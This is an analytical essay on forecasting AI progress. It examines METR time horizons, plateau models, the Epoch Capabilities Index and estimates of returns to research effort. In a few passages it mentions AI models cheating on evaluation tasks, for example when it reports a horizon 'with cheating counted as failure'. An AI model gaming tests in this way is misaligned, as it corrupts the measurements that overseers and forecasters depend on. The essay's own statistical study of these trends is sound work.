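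Suppose the data cover three years and the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, METR's rate since 2023. If the singularity comes ten years after the middle of the window, the curve dips at most 0.63 doublings below a straight line between its end points. If it comes twenty years after, the curve dips at most 0.32 doublings. The two curves' horizons at the middle of the window therefore differ by about a quarter, far less than the usual error in a single AI model's horizon. The likelihood barely changes with the singularity date T, so the posterior for T stays almost the same as the prior.

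The result means that any singularity date from a hyperbola fitted to these data comes from the analyst's assumptions. It is not evidence against a singularity. METR rejects the hyperbola on its tracker because an exponential fitted much better, but that comparison covers only models released up to March 2025, so it leaves out most of the period of faster growth.

METR says on its tracker that it does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. The second reason is sound, but it shows only that the data cannot locate a ceiling. There could still be one not far above the latest models.

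### The dispute over 80% horizons

The LessWrong post also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. That claim depends on what "80%" means when tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. The typical 80% horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which the model succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly drawn tasks of that length.

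Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, on which an AI system succeeds 98%, 80% and 30% of the time. Its typical 80% horizon is one hour. But it succeeds on only 69% of one-hour tasks overall, so its marginal 80% horizon must be shorter. The two definitions agree at 50% in this model because hard and easy tasks cancel out.

The marginal horizon is more useful for someone who wants to know whether an AI model will handle the next task. The post estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical horizon at 21 minutes and its marginal horizon at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published figure of 15 minutes. The post originally described METR's figure as roughly a typical horizon.

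METR staff replied that their figure is closer to the marginal kind. METR fits its logistic curve to all attempts at all tasks of a given length, so the hard tasks already flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon. The author conceded that it was wrong to call METR's method "typical", but maintained that the method matches neither definition exactly.

The two sides still disagreed about whether METR's figures overstate or understate the marginal horizon. The METR researcher expected a better model to raise the marginal horizon above METR's figure, because noise in the human times also flattens METR's curve. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while the post gave about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal one. A statistician who works with METR had built his own Bayesian version, which gave marginal horizons about twice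 METR's for recent AI models.

He suggested that one reason for the gap is that the post uses a single spread for all tasks, including those whose length is only an expert's guess. He recalled that, for some tasks with both a guess and a measured time, only about 60% of the guesses were within a factor of three of the measured time. That noise makes tasks of equal recorded length look more varied than they are, which lowers the marginal horizon. He measured the spread only on tasks that people had completed.

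The claim of a tenfold overstatement is weak as it stands, partly because the reported spread in task difficulty is too small to explain the gap between the typical and marginal horizons. One standard deviation of difficulty corresponded to a factor of 4.7 in task length. In a bell-shaped distribution, 80% of tasks are less than 0.84 standard deviations harder than average, which is a factor of 4.7^0.84, or 3.7. Difficulty alone could therefore make the marginal horizon at most 3.7 times shorter than the typical one, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 26 times shorter. Some of the rest may come from discrimination, which also varies between tasks in the post's model.

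The dispute affects the dates less than the horizons. The table gives the mean dates at 80% success.

| Trend | One month, typical | One month, marginal | 125 years, typical | 125 years, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Feb 2029 | Oct 2030 | Dec 2032 | Aug 2034 |
| Quadratic | Feb 2028 | Jan 2029 | Feb 2030 | Dec 2030 |
| Power law | Apr 2028 | Jun 2029 | Sep 2030 | Sep 2031 |

Dividing every horizon by the same number lowers the trend without changing its slope. The delay is the number of doublings lost multiplied by the doubling time. A factor of 26 is 4.7 doublings, or 20 months on the linear trend at 4.3 months per doubling. On the accelerating trends, doublings are shorter by the time horizons approach 125 years, so the delay in reaching that threshold is only 10 to 12 months. For that threshold, the choice between a linear and a quadratic trend matters more than the choice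 between the two definitions.

### The case for levelling off

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that a plateau was about as well supported as exponential growth. Their simplest curve is h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂), an S-curve with ceiling γ. When they fitted it to the 15 leading models in METR's data up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025.

Their main proposal is a model with two parts:

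h = γ₁·B(d)·(1 + γ₂·R(d))

B is the capability of the base model, and R is the contribution of reasoning, which applies only to AI models that have it. Each follows an S-curve over release dates. Because B and R are multiplied, one can keep growing as the other flattens, and the total can look exponential for years. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth continues only if a new breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives in time.

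Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error in the horizon.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model with flexible splines | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 |

They acknowledge that this comparison is not rigorous. Every curve is scored on the same points it was fitted to, and the two-part model has six trend parameters, while METR's has two. The fitting criteria also differed. METR's curve was fitted by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, the single S-curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself, and the two-part models by maximising the likelihood of the passes and failures.

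The last row of the table shows how much the target matters. With γ₂ set to zero, the two-part exponential model becomes METR's exponential, so it could have fitted at least as well, but its error is more than eight times as large. The ranking therefore reflects both the shape of each curve and how it was fitted.

Scoring a fit by its errors in the horizon itself, rather than in its logarithm, also gives the early models almost no weight. Missing GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes by a factor of two barely changes the score, while the same proportional miss on GPT-5 dominates it. This favours the single S-curve, whose proportional growth is fastest at the start and can only slow down, even though METR's horizons grew faster after 2024 than before.

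Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and later levels off. The logarithm of each S-curve rises more and more slowly, so the logarithm of the product does too. The simplified model in the proof therefore can't produce the speed-up of 2024, but the fitted version can because it adds reasoning partway through.

A later version appeared as a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. *Position* has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but its stated goal is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, without offering a rigorous forecast of its own. It adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

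### The S-curves against later horizons

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the single S-curve placed around June 2025. Leading models released around then had horizons of roughly 100 minutes on the old suite, so the curve's ceiling must have been a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the dataset, had already been measured at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, though the interval included three hours. The ceiling proved too low within weeks of publication, when Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, with a lower limit of 5.3 hours. METR's lowest combined corrections for that model still leave it above five hours.

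Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* makes the same point with a chart on which the next AI model released is far above the curve. It compares the forecast to official projections of solar power, which predicted a levelling-off year after year while installations kept growing. It argues that all exponential growth ends, but not necessarily when someone analyses it.

Instead of fitting a ceiling, the essay proposes Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that an unexplained trend will, on average, continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Dating the trend from 2019 gives another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. The result depends heavily on the starting date. The essay also recommends counting from the last change in the trend's shape, and METR's own figures suggest a change around the start of 2024. Counting from then to May 2026, when the essay appeared,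 raises the chance of another change within two years to about 46%. That change could as easily be a further speed-up as a slowdown.

The two-part model is harder to refute because its forecast matched METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. METR's old seven-month doubling time, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025, gives about four hours for February 2026 and six for July. Both forecasts were therefore too low for Opus 4.6, and its result cannot decide between them. (The newer suite accounts for part of the miss, since it raised the horizons of some recent models.)

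The two-part model's own ceiling is a better test. After the inflection point in June 2026, the reasoning part could at most double, which puts the ceiling near 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had already exceeded that in May, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". This counts against the fitted ceiling, but less strongly than it seems, because the suite is unreliable at that length. In June, METR (2026) reported 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol with cheating counted as failure. That result would fit either a plateau or continued growth.

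METR published its update on 20 November 2026, after the date at which the two forecasts diverge. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, at least on tasks whose solutions a program can check. The two-part model could still hold with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling. But if its supporters keep raising the ceiling after each release, nobody will be able to test its forecasts.

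Evidence from outside METR's suite is mixed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's figures on its own staff's work. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, so both trends may be accurate for their own tasks. In that case, METR's exponential trend would be a poor guide to when AI can take over research work.

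By contrast, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a major piece of evidence was a chart of test scores for all of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, on which the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. The chart would favour the accelerating shapes, but it covers only one company and uses test scores instead of time horizons. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and outsiders cannot check whether another date or shape would fit the scores as well.

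### What would tell the shapes apart

The linear, quadratic and power-law trends give very similar time horizons for the past and fairly similar ones for 2026. If the linear and quadratic trends both pass through about four hours in December 2025, their crossing dates imply roughly 25 and 50 hours a year later. That twofold gap is within the usual error for a single AI model. By December 2027 the trends reach about 170 and 900 hours, a more than fivefold gap. As the time horizon grows from one month to 125 years, it doubles every 4.4 months on average under the linear trend and every 2.4 months under the quadratic.

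Researchers will probably learn first whether growth is levelling off. On a fixed set of tasks, a doubling time of 4.3 months implies that the best horizon in mid-2027 will be about seven times that of mid-2026. The old seven-month trend implies more than a threefold rise, and a plateau implies almost no rise. If the best horizon in mid-2027 were still within a factor of 1.5 of the mid-2026 figure, that would be strong evidence against a steady exponential. A rise of fourfold or more would rule out a plateau that began in 2026.

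METR would have to score both years' models on the same tasks and treat cheating the same way. Its new, longer tasks allow this comparison only if METR retests enough older models on them. Otherwise, a change of task suite could alter the slope of the fitted trend again, as it did in January.

Distinguishing steady from accelerating growth will take until about the end of 2027 and require tasks several hundred hours long, which people will rarely complete under timed conditions. In January 2026, METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR notes that systematic errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could already have distorted the apparent acceleration of 2025. If experts overestimate the longest tasks by a factor of two, the newest models' horizons will be overstated by up to the same factor while older models' horizons stay the same, making a steady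 trend look like an accelerating one. Timing people on even a few of the longest tasks would therefore do more to distinguish the two trends than testing more AI models on METR's existing tasks.

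## The Epoch Capabilities Index: fixing the scale and dating the acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines published scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, which lets it cover more models and a wider range of difficulty than METR's time horizons. Its scale has no natural zero or unit, so infinitely many sets of scores fit the data equally well until Epoch AI fixes both by convention. This ambiguity is harmless, but a more serious one appears when analysts use the index to estimate when progress sped up, because several curves with different forecasts fit the same scores about equally well.

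### How the index works

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

This is the item response formula from the Bayesian analysis of METR's results, with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b, the benchmark's slope, corresponds to discrimination. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two benchmarks have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of about 35 index points on the first and 13 on the second.

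The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. It estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The fit has 253 free parameters, with only about five scores per parameter, and does not use release dates.

### Two exact symmetries

A predicted score depends only on the product α_b(C_m − D_b), and two changes leave this product the same. One is adding the same number δ to every capability and difficulty, since (C + δ) − (D + δ) = C − D. The other is multiplying every capability and difficulty by k and dividing every slope by k, since (α/k)(kC − kD) = α(C − D). The table applies both changes to two invented models and one benchmark.

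| | Original | Shifted by 10 | Stretched twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of model A | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Capability of model B | 3 | 13 | 6 |
| Difficulty | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Predicted score of A | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Predicted score of B | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The data therefore cannot determine the location or unit of the scale at all. The paper fixes both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Converting between the two scales is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. In the paper's units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, so one unit is about 24 index points, and the paper's growth rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

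Statements that depend on the choice of anchors have no meaning by themselves. For example, scores of 150 for GPT-5 and 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Epoch AI's *FAQ* makes the same point about growth rates in points per year. However, shifting or stretching the scale does not change the ratio of two growth rates, so a claim that progress has nearly doubled in speed does not depend on the anchors.

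### What the penalty adds

The paper's fit also includes a penalty on large parameter values, like the one METR used on its slopes. If the penalty covers all the parameters, it selects a single solution even without anchors. Stretching the scale by k changes the penalty to a multiple of

k²(ΣC² + ΣD²) + Σα²/k²

which is smallest at one value of k. Any shift away from an average of zero also raises it. This choice of scale is arbitrary but costs nothing.

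The penalty also affects real predictions because it pulls estimates towards the middle of the scale, especially for models and benchmarks with few informative scores. It also makes the results depend slightly on the choice of anchor. Setting a steep benchmark's slope to 1 makes all capabilities numerically larger, so the same penalty has more effect on them. Switching to other anchor benchmarks changed the paper's estimates very little. The penalty probably caused these small differences, since a fully converged fit without one would give identical results after conversion to one scale.

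Epoch AI has since replaced this procedure with a Bayesian one. It now gives capabilities and difficulties wide, flat priors, makes the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes multiply to 1, and estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. It then rescales each posterior draw so that the two anchor models score 130 and 150. Their scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

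### What anchoring cannot fix

If old models had taken only old benchmarks and new models only new ones, each group of models and benchmarks would have its own zero and unit, and one anchor could fix the scale of only one group. Stretching the old group's scale twofold would double the measured rate of early progress without changing any predicted score, so the data could not show whether progress had sped up. Benchmarks taken by both old and new models prevent this, but if they are few or too easy for the new models, the fit has a ridge, along which different scales fit the data almost equally well.

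The real data are better connected than that, but the early scores are much less certain than the later ones. In a recent edition of the index, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1, more than nine points wide, while the interval for GPT-5.1 is just over two points wide. The gap is larger because both anchor models came out after April 2024.

Benchmarks on which models score close to 0% or 100% produce another ridge. If the best model, with a capability of 2.6 in the paper's units, scores 2% on a new benchmark, a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 4.55 would explain that score, and so would a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 3.57. A weaker model at 2.2 would score 0.9% in the first case and 0.4% in the second, a difference too small to measure reliably. Yet if the highest capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the best model would reach 50% in 3.5 years in the first case and 1.8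 in the second. The paper warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, for which it has few good scores.

The anchors also do not determine the spacing between models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions dictate its intervals. Any claim about acceleration depends on these intervals, because stretching the upper part of the scale more than the lower part would turn steady growth into accelerating growth. The logistic curve rules out such a stretch by assumption. The paper also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. That is reassuring about predicted scores, but two curves can predict scores equally well and still space the models differently.

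### The paper's own checks

The paper's other checks mostly support its overall growth rate. Dropping random sets of benchmarks, repeated 100 times, gave a median rate of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. Requiring fewer benchmarks per model produced more outliers but similar capability estimates.

It also tested whether developers had trained their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report than on ones they do not, equivalent to about 11 weeks of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so this is not good evidence of such training.

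Including models from before 2023 made a larger difference, lowering the growth rate from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. This drop would be expected if progress has sped up, but the earlier models also have the least data.

A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires recognising places from images. The index can therefore rise faster because developers shift effort towards skills its benchmarks happen to cover.

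### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The analysis covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but Epoch AI fitted the trend only to the 17 that set a new record. The trend consists of two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, leaving out those near either end, and chose 8 April 2024 because it gave the smallest sum of squared gaps between the lines and the scores. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

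Epoch AI compared the broken line with only one alternative, a single straight line. It used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds 2 for each parameter to a measure of misfit, so lower is better. The straight line scored 48.8 and the broken line 43.6, an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of a break. This ratio overstates the evidence because there are only 17 points and up to four parameters. A standard small-sample correction, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, reduces the ratio to about 2.

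Epoch AI also resampled its data and refitted both models. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break, and from 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up. So even if there was a single break, its date is uncertain to within about a year and a half.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found a break in April 2024, with a ratio of 1.95. The two findings are not independent, because both analyses use Epoch AI's benchmark data. Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up in METR's time horizons, of 40% in October 2024.

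### Why a searched-for break needs a stricter test

If growth never changed speed, the break date has no true value. Every date gives the same straight line, so the date is exactly non-identifiable. A search will still return the date at which random noise looks most like a bend. An ordinary significance test calculates how often noise would produce so large a bend at one date chosen in advance, so it gives far too small a probability when the date was picked as the best of many.

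Neighbouring dates give almost the same fit, so trying 5,000 dates gives fewer than 5,000 separate chances of finding a false break, but it still makes one much more likely. With 17 evenly spaced points and independent, normally distributed noise, searching the middle 80% of the period and applying an ordinary 5% test would find a break in up to about 24% of datasets that have none.

To correct for this, an analyst can simulate many datasets with a straight trend, run the same search on each, and count how often the best break improves the fit at least as much as the real one did. Published tables for sup-F tests also give critical values for the largest test statistic over a range of dates. For Epoch AI's figures, a mathematical approximation to the simulation gives a probability of about 4%, compared with 0.7% for a date chosen in advance. This is moderate evidence for a change, and 4%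 is probably too low because successive records are not independent.

Epoch AI's resampling does not show whether chance produced the apparent bend. The broken line had the better AIC in 90% of the resampled datasets, but each of them was drawn from the real data and so contained the same bend either way. The paper did run the right kind of test on its own acceleration detector, by simulating data with no acceleration. The detector still flagged one 38% of the time on average. The historical ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the detector's threshold of 2.

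### How a jump can look like a bend

More than one break date can tie for the best fit. In an invented series of ten points, each value is 1 higher than the last, except for an extra jump of 3 between the fifth and sixth. The table shows the results of fitting two connected lines to this series with the break at different places.

| Position of the break | Sum of squared gaps | Slope before | Slope after |
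|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.82 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 5.5 (the real jump) | 5.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 4.82 | 1.54 | 1.00 |

The likelihood has two equal peaks. One implies that growth sped up before the jump, and the other that it slowed down afterwards. A break at the jump itself fits no better than a single straight line. The true slope was 1 throughout, so both peaks give the wrong trend.

This may matter for the April 2024 date, which is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. If those models caused a one-off jump, the fit could easily place the bend too early.

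### Five curves for the same 17 records

The table compares five curves fitted by least squares to Epoch AI's 17 records. The straight line and the single break reproduce Epoch AI's published AIC values, and the other three are new calculations from the same scores. Curves with a jump place it in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The last column extends each curve to 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

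| Curve | Squared gaps | AIC | Final growth, points a year | Forecast for 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 237 | 48.8 | 10.9 | 156.9 |
| Quadratic | 180 | 46.1 | 16.3 | 163.4 |
| Jump, same slope | 161 | 44.2 | 8.8 | 156.0 |
| Single break | 138 | 43.6 | 15.5 | 162.9 |
| Jump and new slope | 133 | 43.0 | 13.5 | 161.1 |

At the end of 2025, a one-off jump of seven points with no lasting speed-up explained the records almost as well as a near-doubling of the growth rate. With the small-sample correction, the jump has the best score of the five curves, though all their scores are within about three points of one another. An analyst who compared only a straight line with a single break would have missed the jump, which forecasts little more than half as much growth as the break.

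The scores from 2026 count strongly against it. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The forecasts from the straight line and the one-off jump are below that interval, and the other three are inside it. Epoch AI had re-estimated the index by then, but the scores of the older leading models moved by only about a point. The lasting speed-up therefore passed a test on data not used to fit it.

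The choice among the three surviving curves is still open. They are about two points apart in June 2026, but by the end of 2027 they reach roughly 182, 187 and 194. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts would be a fivefold difference in the horizon.

Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves in April 2026 did not settle the choice either. Epoch AI found no speed-up on its fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, but that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speed-up could easily have gone undetected. The three measures that did show a speed-up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can train on the results. The speed-up may be smaller for other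 kinds of work.

### How precisely the speed-up can be dated

Epoch AI more recently estimated growth at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The 6-point figure is an average over two very different periods. The best score without reasoning rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year, to GPT-4.5. Reasoning models therefore cannot account for the whole acceleration. However, the nearly flat first year depends heavily on GPT-4's score. If GPT-4's true score was near the bottom of its uncertainty interval, progress in 2023 was faster than it appears.

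The evidence supports a lasting increase in the growth rate of the index, probably by a factor between 1.3 and 3. The increase began between late 2023 and late 2024. The scores do not show whether it began on a particular date, and Epoch AI notes in a summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint.

The same difficulty also affects a possible second acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two estimates from Anthropic's own version of the index, both made after Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Only about two months of data follow the later break, so the new slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's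 score.

A single jump at Mythos Preview was again a serious alternative explanation. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone fit this explanation, but Anthropic's unreleased models, whose scores outsiders cannot check, do not. On Epoch AI's public index, the best score rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 ten months later, or 15 points a year, the same rate as before. Anthropic's best score rose by 23 points a year between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5, but it started about three points behind the leader, so some of Anthropic's acceleration up to June 2026 came from catching up.

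## Returns to research effort: when only a ratio can be estimated

If AI progress has sped up, one possible cause is that AI systems now help with the research that improves them. Better software could do more research and produce still better software, with no extra computers or people. Whether this process could sustain itself depends partly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which economists estimate from past growth in research effort and in its results. But these data often determine only the ratio of two parameters, and a forecast may need the value of each.

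### The law of motion

The standard formula comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies:

growth rate of A = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

For software, A is efficiency, so doubling A halves the compute a program needs to reach the same result. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. It is usually assumed to be at most 1, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same research input, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

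Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the formula to a future in which AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of compute. Doubling efficiency would then double how much research the computers can do, so I is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If λ is smaller, growth slows down.

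The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore r = λ/β > 1. Economists call r the returns to research effort, meaning the number of doublings in efficiency that eventually follow from one doubling of research input.

### Why steady growth reveals only the ratio

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β·log A + λ·log I

Suppose efficiency grows at a constant rate g_A and research input at a constant rate g_I. The left side never changes, so the last two terms must cancel as they grow, which requires β·g_A = λ·g_I. Therefore

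r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

The two growth rates determine the ratio r, but not λ and β separately. Doubling both and adjusting θ would produce exactly the same history, however many years of data there were. Epoch AI could resolve a similar ambiguity in its Capabilities Index by convention because the choice didn't affect forecasts, but here it does.

In a hypothetical field, research input has grown at 50% a year and efficiency at 60%, both compounded continuously. The pairs λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and λ = 0.3, β = 0.25 both fit this history perfectly, and both give r = 1.2. If research input suddenly became ten times larger and then grew at 50% a year as before, the growth rate of efficiency would immediately rise by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4.0, under the first pair and 10^0.3, or about 2.0, under the second.

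| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate before the jump | 60% a year | 60% a year |
| Growth rate just after it | 239% a year | 120% a year |
| Efficiency after 1 year, relative to no jump | 3.1 times | 1.7 times |
| After 5 years | 11 times | 5.4 times |
| Eventually | 16 times | 16 times |

The eventual gain depends only on r, because 10^1.2 is about 16. How soon it arrives depends on λ and β separately.

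The difference is larger if the jump comes from full automation. Suppose AI takes over the research, multiplies the input by ten at once, and from then on supplies an input proportional to A. Efficiency would reach infinity after 4.2 years with the larger exponents and after 16.7 years with the smaller ones. Physical limits would prevent this in either case, but a government would have about four times as long to prepare for the acceleration with the smaller exponents.

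### Four ways to estimate the returns

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey methods for estimating returns to research effort and apply them to real data. The simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. It is exact only under steady growth, so they call it naive and recommend it for rough estimates.

With enough data, an analyst can fit the logarithmic formula above as a linear regression, with log A and log I as the explanatory variables. Efficiency must rise in every interval, since a zero or negative growth rate has no logarithm. The explanatory variables also must not be too strongly correlated. If their correlation is ρ, n observations estimate λ and β separately only as precisely as (1 − ρ²)n observations would if the variables were uncorrelated.

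Erdil and colleagues illustrate this with American total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Its correlation with the number of researchers is 0.974, so the 67 annual observations from 1948 to 2014 provide about as much information as three would if the two were uncorrelated.

Maximum likelihood adds random noise to the law of motion and finds the parameters that make the observed series most probable. It can handle years when productivity falls, and some versions allow for sudden jumps. But the analyst has to decide how the noise depends on research input, and Erdil and colleagues report that this choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

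For American productivity, maximum likelihood gave λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51. Their ratio, r, was 0.245. Erdil and colleagues then refitted the model to 100 resampled datasets. In six, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Among the other 94, r had a median of 0.251 and a standard error of 0.056. The ratio is estimated more precisely than either parameter because the estimates of λ and β vary roughly in proportion to each other.

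That precision depends on assuming that research input matters at all. A test of λ = 0, under which the number of researchers has no effect on productivity, gave a p-value of 0.13, too high to reject that hypothesis. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a well-known 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, used the same data and estimated r at about 0.32 by assuming that λ = 1. Erdil and colleagues reached a similar ratio, but they found that the data alone give little reason to believe that research input matters, as both estimates assume.

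### Chess, the best-documented software

The open-source chess program Stockfish has much richer records. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its playing strength, converted into gains in efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests of proposed changes the project completed each day. These two series are less closely correlated than those for the American economy, so the data provide some information about each exponent separately.

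| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The estimate of r is below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but its 95% interval of about 0.53 to 1.12 does not rule out such an acceleration. The evidence that testing affects progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004). A model that included research input predicted the held-out last fifth of the series only slightly better than one without it. Erdil and colleagues chose that split so the fit would include a sudden gain in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network.

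The naive method divides the 55% annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% annual growth in its testing, which gives an r of about 2.4, nearly three times the maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.825. If r is 0.825, 23% growth in testing would eventually support only about 19% growth in efficiency. Most of the observed growth must then be temporary, and the naive method wrongly treats it as permanent.

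Erdil and colleagues also warn that causation may run both ways, since fast progress could raise research input if volunteers contribute more when a project looks promising. The estimate could then be too high or too low.

### One observation and a prior

For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured research input by the number of people publishing papers in each field. A likelihood built from one observation cannot determine four parameters (θ, λ, β and the amount of noise), so they combined it with a prior. The table gives posterior medians for r with 90% intervals.

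| Field | Median r | 90% interval | Naive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1. According to Epoch AI's summary, none of these results is statistically significant, although the interval for SAT solvers starts at 1.28. The data for SAT solvers are weak, however, because the rate of progress comes from a statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

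The intervals look surprisingly narrow for a single observation, given that the prior for r had a 90% interval of 0.027 to 37.5. Much of the narrowing comes from another part of the prior, under which each field's initial growth rate is usually close to r times the growth rate of its research input. This is nearly the assumption behind the naive method, so most of the medians are close to the naive ratios. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this choice has a large effect and that, with so little data, they cannot test whether the model fits.

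The assumption was badly wrong for chess. If the naive ratio were also about three times too high in these four fields, only SAT solvers would have an r above 1. There is no particular reason to expect the same error in every field, but the posterior intervals do not fully allow for an error that large.

The individual exponents are much less certain than their ratio, r. For computer vision, the 90% interval for λ spans a twentyfold range, from 0.29 to 6.0, compared with a threefold range for r. The median for λ is 1.41, so more than half the posterior probability lies above 1, where adding researchers would speed up progress more than proportionally. An analyst who believed that researchers duplicate each other's work would choose a prior that excludes values above 1.

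Erdil and colleagues describe long, flat directions in the likelihood rather than separate peaks. They also found that a common sampling algorithm, which follows the slope of the posterior, could perform poorly when there was little data. A less efficient algorithm sometimes explored the posterior better, but it could not add information about λ and β.

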